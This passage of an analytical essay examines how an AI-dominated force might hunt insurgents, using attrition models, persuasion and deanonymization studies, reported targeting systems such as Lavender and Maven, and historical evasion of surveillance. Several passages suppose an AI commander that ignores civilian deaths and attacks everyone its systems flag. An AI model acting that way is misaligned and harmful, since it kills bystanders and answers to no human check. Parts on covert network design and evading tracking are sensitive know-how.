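A fight between two AI systems would not necessarily leave people better off. *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* (Kress, 2020) reviews a mathematical model of wars with three or more sides, in which each side can keep shifting its fire between enemies. In the model, either one side can beat all the others combined, or they wear each other down until none is left. If all sides fight equally well, a side in a three-way war wins only if it is larger than the other two together. The model has no truces, so it is too bleak as a forecast, but in it the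 weakest side gains no advantage when its two stronger enemies also fight each other.

### Informers and persuasion

An AI might be better than human officers at recruiting informers. *The Role of Intelligence in COIN* (2009), a work on counterinsurgency, concludes that messages work best when they use credible information and aim to separate particular people or groups from the insurgency. Officers have rarely had the time or the language skills to do this with everyone in a district, but an AI could hold separate conversations with all the residents at once.

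AI systems are already good at such conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI systems changed opinions by 5.9 percentage points more than professional canvassers did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

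The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

It is less clear that this would produce informers. The participants risked nothing by agreeing, whereas a villager who informs on guerrillas might be killed for it. Kalyvas's work suggests that such a villager thinks mostly about safety. The participants had also volunteered for a paid study and talked for a median of 14 minutes, and an AI can't talk to someone who has no phone or doesn't answer. The effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10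 months later. That matters less here than it would in an election, because an army may need only one message from an informer, and an AI can easily repeat the conversation.

Machines might also make it safer to inform on insurgents. Iraqis stopped talking to the 101st Airborne when they saw it was about to leave. A machine garrison does not need time off or replacement by an unfamiliar unit, so people could expect it to be there next year. If Kalyvas is right that people tend to cooperate with whoever controls the place where they live, some would probably inform for an AI government too, even if they hated it.

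Persuasion on this scale could backfire. Small Wars Journal's *AI Enhanced Risks to Irregular Warfare* (2025) argues that the population's response decides whether an operation succeeds, and that AI will make this response faster and harder to predict. A message that offends people could turn a province against the sender before any human officer had read it.

### What the machines still need

So far, most of the changes favour the stronger side, but its dependence on the infrastructure on Gruetzemacher's list, from data centres to electricity, is a weakness.

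The large AI workforces that people predict would need many chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the biggest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion human-level systems by 2030, depending on how much computation a human brain does. The estimate assumes computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so these would draw about 70 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of 70 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per watt, and controlling one region would take far fewer systems. But an AI workforce shrinks in proportion to the chips and power it loses, and replacing advanced chips takes specialised factories that can't be hidden in a village.

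Machines in the field need charging, fuel and spare parts. The mechanised armies Lyall and Wilson studied depended on large bases for such support, and an automated army would probably depend on them even more. Feldman and colleagues argue that developers also have to keep retraining the software in autonomous weapons as the battlefield changes, and that an army might have to withdraw a whole class of weapons for inspection if an enemy learned to turn them on their operators.

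Retraining also limits how long insurgents can exploit any weakness they find in a machine. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, its people covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at his elephants, which panicked and fled. The siege failed, but from then on he housed his elephants with pigs to get them used to the animals.

The machines also need human labour for now. Davidson and colleagues say that building robots able to match people at every task would take significant technological progress. Until then, people have to lay cables, drive lorries, mend turbines and replace broken parts. A human ruler who has dismissed his infantry still has to trust these workers. An AI commander depends on them even more, because it can't do any physical job without a robot or a willing person.

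The technicians who repair the machines can strike, defect or pass on information, so a machine army keeps some of the weaknesses of a human one. But a few thousand technicians are easier to pay well and guard closely than several hundred thousand conscripts, and fewer are needed as robots improve. Resistance that relies on these technicians would have a better chance early on than after the machines can maintain themselves.

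### What it is worth to stay hidden

A simple mathematical model shows how much guerrillas gain from being hard to see. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester described battles with equations in which each side's losses depend on the other's size and effectiveness. Deitchman adapted the equations to guerrilla war in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962).

Let *x* be the number of regular soldiers and *y* the number of guerrillas. The guerrillas attack from ambush and can aim, so the regulars' losses depend only on how many guerrillas are shooting:

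dx/dt = −a·y

The regulars fire into an area without seeing anyone. Their shots hit more often when more guerrillas are there, so the guerrillas' losses depend on both numbers:

dy/dt = −b·x·y

Here *a* and *b* measure how deadly each side's fire is. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves b·x·dx = a·dy. Adding up the losses from the start of the fight, when the numbers were x₀ and y₀, gives:

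(b/2)·(x₀² − x²) = a·(y₀ − y)

The guerrillas win if *x* reaches zero while some of them are still alive. Setting *x* to zero shows that this happens when:

a·y₀ > (b/2)·x₀²

Suppose 1,000 regulars face 100 guerrillas, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.000001 per day. At first the guerrillas kill one regular a day, and the regulars kill one guerrilla every ten days. The left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 0.5, so the guerrillas win. The last regular dies a little over four years after the fighting starts, when 50 guerrillas are left.

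If the regulars can see their targets, each is as deadly as a guerrilla, and the guerrillas fall at a rate of 0.01·x. The value of x² − y² then stays constant throughout the fight. It starts at 1,000² − 100² = 990,000, so about 995 regulars survive the fight, which lasts ten days.

The regulars rout the guerrillas in the second version because they can see them and because their fire is deadlier. A regular firing blind began by killing 0.0001 guerrillas a day, and the second version raises that rate 100 times. If the regulars could see but killed only at their original starting rate, the result would be a draw, with both sides wiped out. An armed drone might well provide both sight and deadlier fire, because the sensor that finds a person can also guide the weapon.

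Hiding part of the force helps less than one might expect. Kress gives a formula for cases in which the regulars can see some of the guerrillas. In this example, it shows how much deadlier the regulars must become to get a draw:

| Share of guerrillas the regulars can see | Increase in the regulars' kill rate needed for a draw |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | about 65% |
| 50% | about 23% |
| 80% | about 7% |
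| All | 0% |

An army that can see half of its enemies has already overcome more than three-quarters of the disadvantage of fighting blind.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and shouldn't be used to predict a war. *A mathematical model of attrition data* (1995) found that Lanchester's basic laws fit the losses in historical battles poorly. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) reports that the ratio of forces also poorly predicts who wins a battle. Deitchman himself thought that regulars could win with the right weapons, tactics and group sizes. His model assumes that both sides fight to the last person, nobody joins the guerrillas, no factory replaces losses, and no civilians are present.

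### Recruits and replacements

*Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (Kress and Szechtman, 2009) adds civilians and recruits. In its model, which Kress summarises in his review, poor intelligence leads the army to kill civilians, and anger at the deaths brings the guerrillas new members.

Imagine that the army kills 100 people and that every four civilian deaths produce one recruit. If 20 of the dead were guerrillas, the other 80 deaths bring in 20 replacements, and the insurgency is no smaller than before. More generally, let *μ* be the share of the army's fire that good information directs at guerrillas, and *θ* the number of recruits per civilian death. The army can't eradicate the insurgency, however large it is, if:

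μ ≤ θ/(1 + θ)

If each civilian death produces one recruit, the army has to direct more than half of its fire correctly to win, and it can still lose if the insurgency starts out large enough. The army does worse if information becomes scarcer as the number of guerrillas falls, which seems realistic. The last few are the hardest to find, so the army makes more mistakes and the insurgency grows back. In that case, the army can contain the insurgency at a low level but never wipe it out.

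An AI-dominated force could escape this trap by identifying people more accurately, or by replacing its losses fast enough and ignoring the civilian dead. Kress considers an army whose reinforcements increase with the number of guerrillas. If the reinforcements arrive at least as fast as the guerrillas can destroy them, the army keeps growing and eventually destroys the insurgency, doing enormous harm to the civilians around it. Few human governments could find that many willing soldiers. A drone factory could keep up the pace for as long as it had parts and power, so the insurgents' chances in such a war would depend on whether they could interrupt its supplies.

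Kress concludes that a state can't eradicate an insurgency unless it completely ignores civilian casualties. A human ruler, even one with an automated army, usually still has to consider how some people will react. An AI commander might not have to consider anyone's reaction. Hiding among civilians would then protect insurgents only if the machines had trouble finding them or ran short of replacements.

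The number of recruits per civilian death isn't fixed either. People who see no chance of beating the machines may grieve without joining the insurgency, and fewer will have a reason to join if the machines rarely kill the wrong person. Accurate targeting would therefore weaken an insurgency both by killing its members faster and by reducing recruitment.

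## How AI is used to find people

Armies have mostly found insurgents by asking the people who live among them. An AI-dominated force could rely more on the traces people leave, such as phone signals, camera footage and payments. It would have to collect this data, link it to a particular person, decide whether that person is a target, locate them, and act before they move. Soldiers call the process from first detection to attack the "kill chain". AI can speed up every step, but it is much more reliable at some than at others.

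### Collecting data

Much of the equipment that reveals where people are belongs to them or their city, not to an army. In October 2023 the Israeli army was tracking more than a million phones in Gaza through the cell towers they connected to, according to press reports collected by Human Rights Watch (2024). Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, so this was nearly every phone in the territory. Screens at a command headquarters showed a map of 620 blocks, each coloured by how many of its residents had left. Israel also hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and watched through them for years, according to *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a Financial Times investigation published in The Irish Times.

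Surveillance produces more footage than any staff could watch. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment. Maven has since grown to combine satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence reports. Heat sensors on drones add many more hours of footage. They detect people in the dark, but also animals and engines, which software has to tell apart. Card payments also record a place and time, without a camera.

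Stored data can be used years later, by people its subjects never expected. Human Rights Watch found that Israel's tools drew on data from before the war. Some of it was badly out of date. Files the army put online, apparently by mistake, contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Governments also look for data that others have gathered. In NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, described apparent Iranian spying on organisations that hold rich data about people in the region, probably to find dissidents.

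### Linking records to a person

A phone number or username is of limited use until someone connects it to a name, which takes little information. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. In one set of mobile phone records, knowing where someone was at four different times singled out 95 per cent of people, since hardly anyone shares a home, a workplace and two other stops with a stranger. Payments and camera sightings also show where a person was and when.

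Those methods needed orderly data that a computer could match entry by entry. A skilled investigator might need hours to identify someone from ordinary writing, so few people who wrote under false names were worth the effort. Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, have removed this protection.

In one study, researchers took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave an AI agent a summary of what each user had written and let it search the web. The agent identified 226 of the users correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and offered no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

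In a larger test without web searches, the system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. When the researchers made it cautious enough that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it still found 45 per cent of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1 per cent. A larger pool gave people only modest protection. When 90 per cent of its answers were right, the system found 68 per cent of accounts in a pool of 1,000 and 55 per cent in a pool of 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that it would find about 27 per cent in a pool of 100 million, though nobody has tested a pool close to that size.

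People who wrote less were harder to match. In a test using only Reddit film discussions, the system matched 3 per cent of people who had mentioned a single film in both sets of posts and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These results probably overstate the danger to careful people. The forum users had all published their identities, so they presumably gave away more than someone in hiding would, and the method can't identify a person who writes nothing. Lermen and colleagues point out that the models use the same clues a good investigator would notice. But the models cost much less, so a government that could once afford to unmask a few hundred critics could now try to unmask a million for a few million dollars.

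### Flagging suspects in Gaza

Once records have names attached, software can search them for people who resemble known insurgents. The best-documented military example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

Human Rights Watch pieced together how Lavender probably works. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation on a tool for "finding new terrorists", which he said the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The software starts with a list of suspected militants and a much larger population that nobody has classified. It learns which features the suspects have in common, then searches for them in everyone else. Officers reportedly choose the score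 above which a person counts as a target. If they lower it, the software flags more militants and more bystanders.

Outsiders don't know which features Lavender uses. A 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, describes a very similar machine. The warning signs it mentions include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Insurgents change phones and addresses to avoid surveillance, but families also change them after their homes are bombed.

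The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed Lavender in April 2024. Their sources were six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Other outlets relayed the main claims:

- Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets, and officers had approval to attack anyone it identified, as Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, reports.
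- The army approved its wide use after a random sample suggested that it was right 90 per cent of the time, according to Ynetnews.
- Human reviews were sometimes as short as 20 seconds, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).
- The army accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant, according to Fortune (2024).

The IDF denied most of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said analysts had to check every target independently, and commanders had to weigh the expected harm to civilians each time. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

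The denial that the army uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, which described software doing roughly that. But the presentation can't show how much officers relied on the scores once the war began. The public has only conflicting accounts of that, from six anonymous officers and from the army. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems, but judges from the available evidence that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

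If the 90 per cent figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The figure does not measure how many militants Lavender missed. Its accuracy also depends on the information officers used to check the sample. If they relied on the same phone records and contacts that had raised the suspicion, they would have accepted some of the mistakes as correct.

### Fixing a location

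An army that has a person's name and score still needs their location to strike. It can track the person's phone, but Human Rights Watch argues that neither tower signals nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough alone for a precise strike. The phone may also have changed hands, as phones often do in a war.

Israel reportedly got around some of the imprecision of phone tracking with a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a marked person reaches a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function. If the army already knows the address, it doesn't need the phone's exact location, only evidence that the person has probably come home. His family is likely to be there too. Yuval Abraham, the reporter behind the +972 investigation, told Democracy Now! that the system was designed to catch people at home at night with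 their families.

Photographs can reveal a location without any phone data. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose AI models on single images from Google Street View. Many of the models had a median error of less than 300 kilometres, which is accurate enough to identify a region but not a house. Access to extra tools cut the error by up to 30.6 per cent.

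How accurately an AI model can locate a photograph depends heavily on what else is known about the picture. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, found that a revealing caption on a Korean street scene mattered more than the model's size or design. The models were also biased towards guessing major cities. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models did well on images like those people post on social media and struggled with less distinctive scenes, so a picture of a café terrace is riskier than one of a bare hillside. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model located private photographs far more accurately than non-experts did. These works all date from 2025, and newer models probably make smaller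 errors.

### Acting before the target moves

Even an exact location soon goes out of date if the target can move, so the last step depends mostly on speed. The United States has used Maven to shorten this step in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Before the war, Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post sources quoted in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). One source said that planning that used to take weeks now happened almost in real time.

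Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed that they were using AI but did not name the systems. He said that AI could do in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

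These totals don't show that AI is good at finding people. The targets included missile sites, ships, air defences and command posts, which are larger than a person and mostly can't be hidden in a crowd. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven, also declined to tell Newsmax how well the system had performed.

This speed can endanger civilians. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but O'Connor cites media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI could speed up such errors if it simply copies what armies already do.

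The speed did not bring victory either. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. President Trump and his vice-president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in that month's elections. This is close to what Mack would have predicted, although Iran is a state with an army, not a guerrilla movement.

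### Maduro and Khamenei

AI may have helped with two operations aimed at individuals in 2026. The evidence is thin for the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in January, and it does not establish that AI located him. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude in the operation, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, and Anthropic would not tell Fox News whether it was true. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has publicly credited the agency's cyber intelligence with helping to capture Maduro (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says*).

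Israeli jets killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, at his Tehran compound on the first day of the war. The Irish Times reported that hacked cameras showed where his bodyguards parked. Algorithms added the guards' addresses, shifts and routes to work, and the officials they usually protected. The routines of the people around Khamenei could therefore expose him even if he was careful himself. Israel also analysed billions of data points about who was connected to whom, to find people whose importance was not obvious. Software had automated much of the work of following individuals, which once required slow visual checks.

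A senior Israeli defence official confirmed to NPR that the traffic cameras helped locate Khamenei. NPR did not confirm the wider account of the data analysis, but an Israeli journalist told the broadcaster that Israel had very likely used techniques that a layperson would call AI. O'Connor writes that Maven helped with the opening strikes, including the one on Khamenei, but gives no source for Maven's part in his death.

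AI was not enough by itself in any of these accounts. Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that a target is present. The cameras and phone networks indicated that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead, but the CIA had more concrete information from a human source. Khamenei was also at his office in daylight, not in hiding. Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either of his two bunkers. His case shows how closely a state can watch a famous man with a known address after years of preparation. Fighting an insurgency is different because the army has to pick thousands of unknown people out of a population of millions.

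### Why most flags are wrong when targets are rare

Suppose that 10,000 insurgents live among 10 million people. A system scans everyone, correctly flags 90 per cent of the insurgents, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 9,000 insurgents and 99,900 other people, so only about 8 per cent of the people it flags are insurgents.

The general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

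share of flags that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here *p* is the share of the population who are insurgents, *s* is the share of insurgents the system catches, and *f* is the share of other people it wrongly flags. When *p* is as small as one in a thousand, the share of flagged people who are insurgents depends mostly on *f*. If a system caught every insurgent but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of other people, only 9 per cent of the people it flagged would be insurgents.

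Lavender's reported 90 per cent looks far better than this for two reasons. Its flags imply that militants made up about 1.5 per cent of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people, 15 times the share of insurgents in the example. Its 3,700 wrong flags also amount to fewer than 2 for every 1,000 people. Whether the error rate was really that low depends on the disputed sample.

A second test can help a great deal. If it is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 8,100 of the 9,000 insurgents and only 999 of the 99,900 others. Now 89 per cent of the flags are right, although the army has lost track of another 900 insurgents. But the improvement shrinks quickly if the second test tends to repeat the first one's mistakes:

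| Share of wrongly flagged people whom the second test also flags | Others still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 999 | 89% |
| 10% | 9,990 | 45% |
| 50% | 49,950 | 14% |

Tests often repeat each other's mistakes because they rely on the same misleading facts. An insurgent's brother may live at the same address, call the same people and appear in the same photographs. Tests based on phone records, camera images and social contacts would all flag him. A taxi driver or a pharmacist might meet several insurgents a week without knowing it. Two systems trained on the same list of suspects would also reproduce any errors in that list, and an outdated record will cause errors in every system that uses it.

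A human reviewer doesn't necessarily provide an independent check. Someone who has 20 seconds and sees only the evidence behind the flag will probably agree with it. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept trusting automated results even when other information contradicted them. The CIA's source in Tehran was valuable partly because a person can be wrong in different ways from a camera, but armies can't recruit a source close to each of 108,900 suspects.

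It is also hard to prove that a system makes few enough mistakes. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their system could find 9 per cent of the people who have a match, with 90 per cent of its answers right, even if only one search in 10,000 has a match to find. That would require a rate of no more than about one false alarm per million searches. The researchers tested the system on about 5,000 people who had no match, too few to distinguish that rate from one in 10,000. At the higher rate, only about 8 per cent of its answers would be right.

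An army that wants to avoid mistakes has to investigate everyone the first test flags. At one working day per person, 1,000 investigators would need about five months, and many insurgents would have moved by then. AI investigators could work faster, but they would be more likely than humans to repeat the first system's mistakes.

A force that doesn't care about mistakes, as might be the case under an AI commander, can skip the second test. If it attacked or detained everyone on the first list, it would reach 9,000 of the 10,000 insurgents at once, and about 11 other people for each insurgent. It could lower the threshold to reach more insurgents. False positives would protect insurgents much less from such a force than from a careful army.

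Errors would hurt even this force, because it would use most of its weapons or prison cells on people who were no threat to it, and its killings could lead others to join the insurgents. In Kress and Szechtman's model, an army with 8 per cent accuracy can't eradicate an insurgency if every 11 civilian deaths produce one recruit. At 89 per cent accuracy, each civilian death would have to produce about eight recruits to prevent the army from eradicating the insurgency.

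The force would also miss 1,000 insurgents, a tenth of the movement. Most of them would probably be people whose phone use, purchases and friends look ordinary, or who leave very few records for a machine to search.

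## How hunted groups have avoided tracking, and at what cost

Leaving few records is harder for insurgents than for people who only want to hide, because insurgents also have to pass on orders, move weapons and find recruits, and any of these can give them away. Even so, several groups have stayed hidden from much stronger enemies for months or years, though hiding usually made them worse at fighting.

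### The courier who led to bin Laden

Osama bin Laden evaded the United States for almost ten years after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001. He told his deputies to communicate by letter and avoid phones and the internet, according to Time's *The Last Days of Osama bin Laden*. Collins's *The Abbottabad Documents* quotes bin Laden's claim, made in the last week of his life, that American technology could not catch a fighter who made no security error.

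This left the Americans little to intercept, but someone had to carry the messages. The White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials*, given on the night of the raid in May 2011, describes a search for one courier that took most of the decade. Detainees had given interrogators his nickname and said that bin Laden trusted him. The CIA learned his identity about four years before the raid, learned the areas where he worked about two years later, and found his house in August 2010. Arab News reports that a chance interception of the courier's phone call led the CIA to him, which the officials at the briefing did not mention. Another official, quoted by The Washington Times (2011), said that bin Laden's reliance on couriers was "precisely what led us to the compound".

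The house then led analysts to suspect that bin Laden was there. It was about eight times the size of its neighbours and had walls up to 18 feet high. It was worth about $1 million but had no telephone or internet connection, and the residents burned their rubbish while their neighbours put theirs out for collection. A third family lived there, and its size and makeup matched those of the family analysts expected to find with bin Laden. Officials said the courier's caution had strengthened their belief that they were on the right track. A house without a phone line might have attracted no attention in a poor village.

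Bin Laden's precautions against being tracked slowed his communication. He waited up to two or three months for a reply, so he could manage perhaps four to six exchanges a year with a distant commander. The drone strikes in Waziristan, al-Qaeda's refuge in Pakistan's tribal areas, worried him so much that he wanted most of his men to leave, and he advised his son to move only under heavy cloud. The 17 letters in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Letters from Abbottabad* show him pleading with affiliated groups to stop attacks that were killing Muslims. The delays probably made it harder to restrain these groups, although they might have ignored faster messages too.

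Bin Laden's house was offline, but couriers reportedly carried his messages out on flash drives and emailed them from distant internet cafés. This system failed all at once because he had kept copies of the correspondence at home. American commandos took about 100 flash drives from the house, and officials expected the email addresses and phone numbers on them to lead to many new inquiries, according to Kompas (2011).

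### Decoys in Kosovo and messengers in a war game

Serbian forces in Kosovo had to hide an army, including its tanks, during NATO's 78-day bombing campaign in 1999. NATO aircraft bombed mostly from high altitude to protect their pilots. The Serbs hid vehicles in woods and villages and put out dummy tanks, guns and bridges. At the end of the war, American officials claimed that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. NATO lowered the figure to 93 after a review that autumn. Newsweek reported in 2000 that investigators on the ground had found only 14 wrecked tanks. NATO's defenders answered that the Serbs had removed many of the wrecks, and the number remains disputed.

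Serbia lost the war in Kosovo even if the lowest count is correct. Its army left with most of its equipment, but it left because the government gave in after Russia had withdrawn its diplomatic support and NATO had bombed power stations, bridges and factories in Serbia. Concealment saved the tanks but couldn't protect this infrastructure. The decoys also only had to fool pilots flying three miles up, often through cloud, whereas today's small drones can observe targets from much closer.

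The Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American war game, is the usual example of messengers defeating modern surveillance. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the weaker side, sent orders by motorcycle and signalled to aircraft with lights, which left his opponents little to intercept. His surprise attack with missiles and small boats sank 16 American ships. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what his forces could do, and he resigned his command in protest.

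The argument over the rules has two reasonable sides. The exercise cost about $250 million and had other ideas to test, so stopping after the opening days would have wasted most of it. But the organisers later acknowledged in their report that the restrictions had in effect scripted the ending. Some critics also claim that the simulation delivered Van Riper's motorcycle messages without realistic delays. If they are right, his side got the benefit of couriers without the delays that bin Laden had to accept. The game is decent evidence that a surprise can work once against an opponent who relies on interception, but it provides very little evidence about months of fighting by messenger, because the organisers never let that happen.

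### Hamas's surprise and Hezbollah's pagers

Hamas hid its preparations for the attack of 7 October 2023 from Israel's army, one of the most watchful in the world. A small group reportedly planned the attack for about two years and talked on wired phones in tunnels. Most of the fighters learned of it only hours before it began. Hamas apparently didn't tell its allies either, and it got less help from them as a result. Hezbollah joined in with only limited fire across the Lebanese border, and Iran reportedly told Hamas that it would not enter the war because it had received no warning.

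Secrecy only partly explains why Hamas's attack surprised Israel. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year earlier. Officers judged that Hamas could not carry it out, and a colonel dismissed an analyst's warning that Hamas was rehearsing it. Israeli officials also believed that Hamas didn't want a war.

Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, stayed hidden for about a year after the war there began. He mostly avoided electronic devices and relied on couriers, much as bin Laden had. Israeli soldiers killed him in October 2024 after running into him by chance in Rafah, and recognised him only afterwards. Tunnels had also helped him hide. In *Hell Divers*, a paper on future asymmetric war, Wong (2024) argues that tunnels can still outlast surveillance from above, and that wireless drones can't travel far underground because they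 lose their signal. Many drones in the war in Ukraine have since used a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of a radio signal, so tunnels may give less protection than they did.

Hezbollah tried to escape Israeli tracking by moving to simpler equipment. Early in 2024 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told members to give up their mobile phones. Many used pagers instead, which receive messages without revealing their location. Israeli intelligence had secretly arranged to supply pagers containing explosives. They blew up on 17 September 2024, and Hezbollah's radios blew up the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded about 3,000. On 27 September, Israel killed Nasrallah in his underground headquarters.

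Hezbollah's pagers worked as intended for only a few months. A pager may well be harder to track than a phone, but the group had to buy thousands of them, and whoever controlled the supply could attack thousands of people at once. This weakness would be worse against an AI that ran factories and shipping, because insurgents could trust very little that they hadn't made themselves.

### Moving under constant surveillance

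Soldiers from powerful countries now face some of the same problems. American military writers use the term "ubiquitous technical surveillance" for the constant collection and linking of data about people's movements and contacts. Small Wars Journal's *Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance and the Renewal of Irregular Warfare* (2026) reports that the CIA calls it an "existential threat".

A second article, *One Operator Cannot Resist the Surveillance Economy* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), describes how this affects small special forces teams. They move less, and cautious commanders restrict them further, so each operation takes more resources and achieves less. Morale suffers when people assume that someone is watching every purchase and journey. Teams also struggle to form alliances because meeting a foreign partner discreetly has become so difficult. This difficulty would be especially serious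 for insurgents, given how much outside help has mattered to them.

Both articles argue that better human judgment and training in leaving fewer traces can restore freedom of movement. Neither offers a case or a measurement to support this, and the later article's title suggests a less hopeful conclusion. A few careful people can reduce the data they produce themselves, but they can't control what neighbours' cameras, shops and airlines record about them.

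In Ukraine, drones watch a strip many kilometres deep on both sides of the front and can strike almost anything they see there. By 2025, infantry often walked to their positions in groups of two or three, because a vehicle or a larger group would attract drones. Some Ukrainian soldiers stayed in the same position for more than 100 days because relieving them was too dangerous. Small groups could slip past the defenders, but they were usually too weak to exploit this. Wong notes that troops also used tunnels to get around the defenders of Avdiivka.

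These armies had supply lines, hospitals, air defences and drones of their own. Insurgents under the same surveillance would have much less. Their one advantage would be that in a working city they would look like everyone else until the machines identified them, whereas soldiers stand out as targets in an emptied battle zone.

### Secrecy against communication

Members of a covert group need to reach one another, but a captured member can expose anyone they have been in contact with. *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) models this trade-off mathematically. It treats each person as a point and each contact between people as a line, then looks for the network that best balances communication against the risk of exposure.

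*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out their formulas. For a network of *n* people, communication is:

I = n(n − 1) / (sum of the distances between all pairs, counted in both directions)

The distance between two people is the smallest number of steps a message needs to get from one to the other. *I* is one divided by the average distance, so it is 1 if everyone can talk to everyone directly, and it falls as messages pass through more people.

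Secrecy is the share of the network that should stay hidden after the enemy finds one member:

S = sum of αᵢ·uᵢ over all members

Here αᵢ is the probability that the enemy finds person *i*, and uᵢ is the share of the group that remains hidden if that person is found. The best network has the highest S × I.

Suppose a group has seven members, and anyone the enemy finds exposes all of their direct contacts. In a star, one person in the centre knows the six others, who don't know each other. If the enemy finds one of the six, it also learns who is in the centre, and five people stay hidden. If it finds the person in the centre, it finds everyone. In a ring, each person knows two neighbours, so finding any one member exposes three people in total and leaves four hidden.

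| | Star | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps between two members | 1.71 | 2 |
| Communication (*I*) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Secrecy (*S*) if all members are equally easy to find | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| S × I | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Secrecy (*S*) if members with more contacts are easier to find | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| S × I | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The star does best if the enemy is equally likely to find any member. But the centre handles every message, so an enemy that analyses who contacts whom will probably notice it. The lower rows assume that members with more contacts are more likely to be found. The centre's chance of being found then rises from 14 to 37 per cent, and the ring does better than the star. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers found that the best structures under this assumption are rings with some extra links, or wheels.

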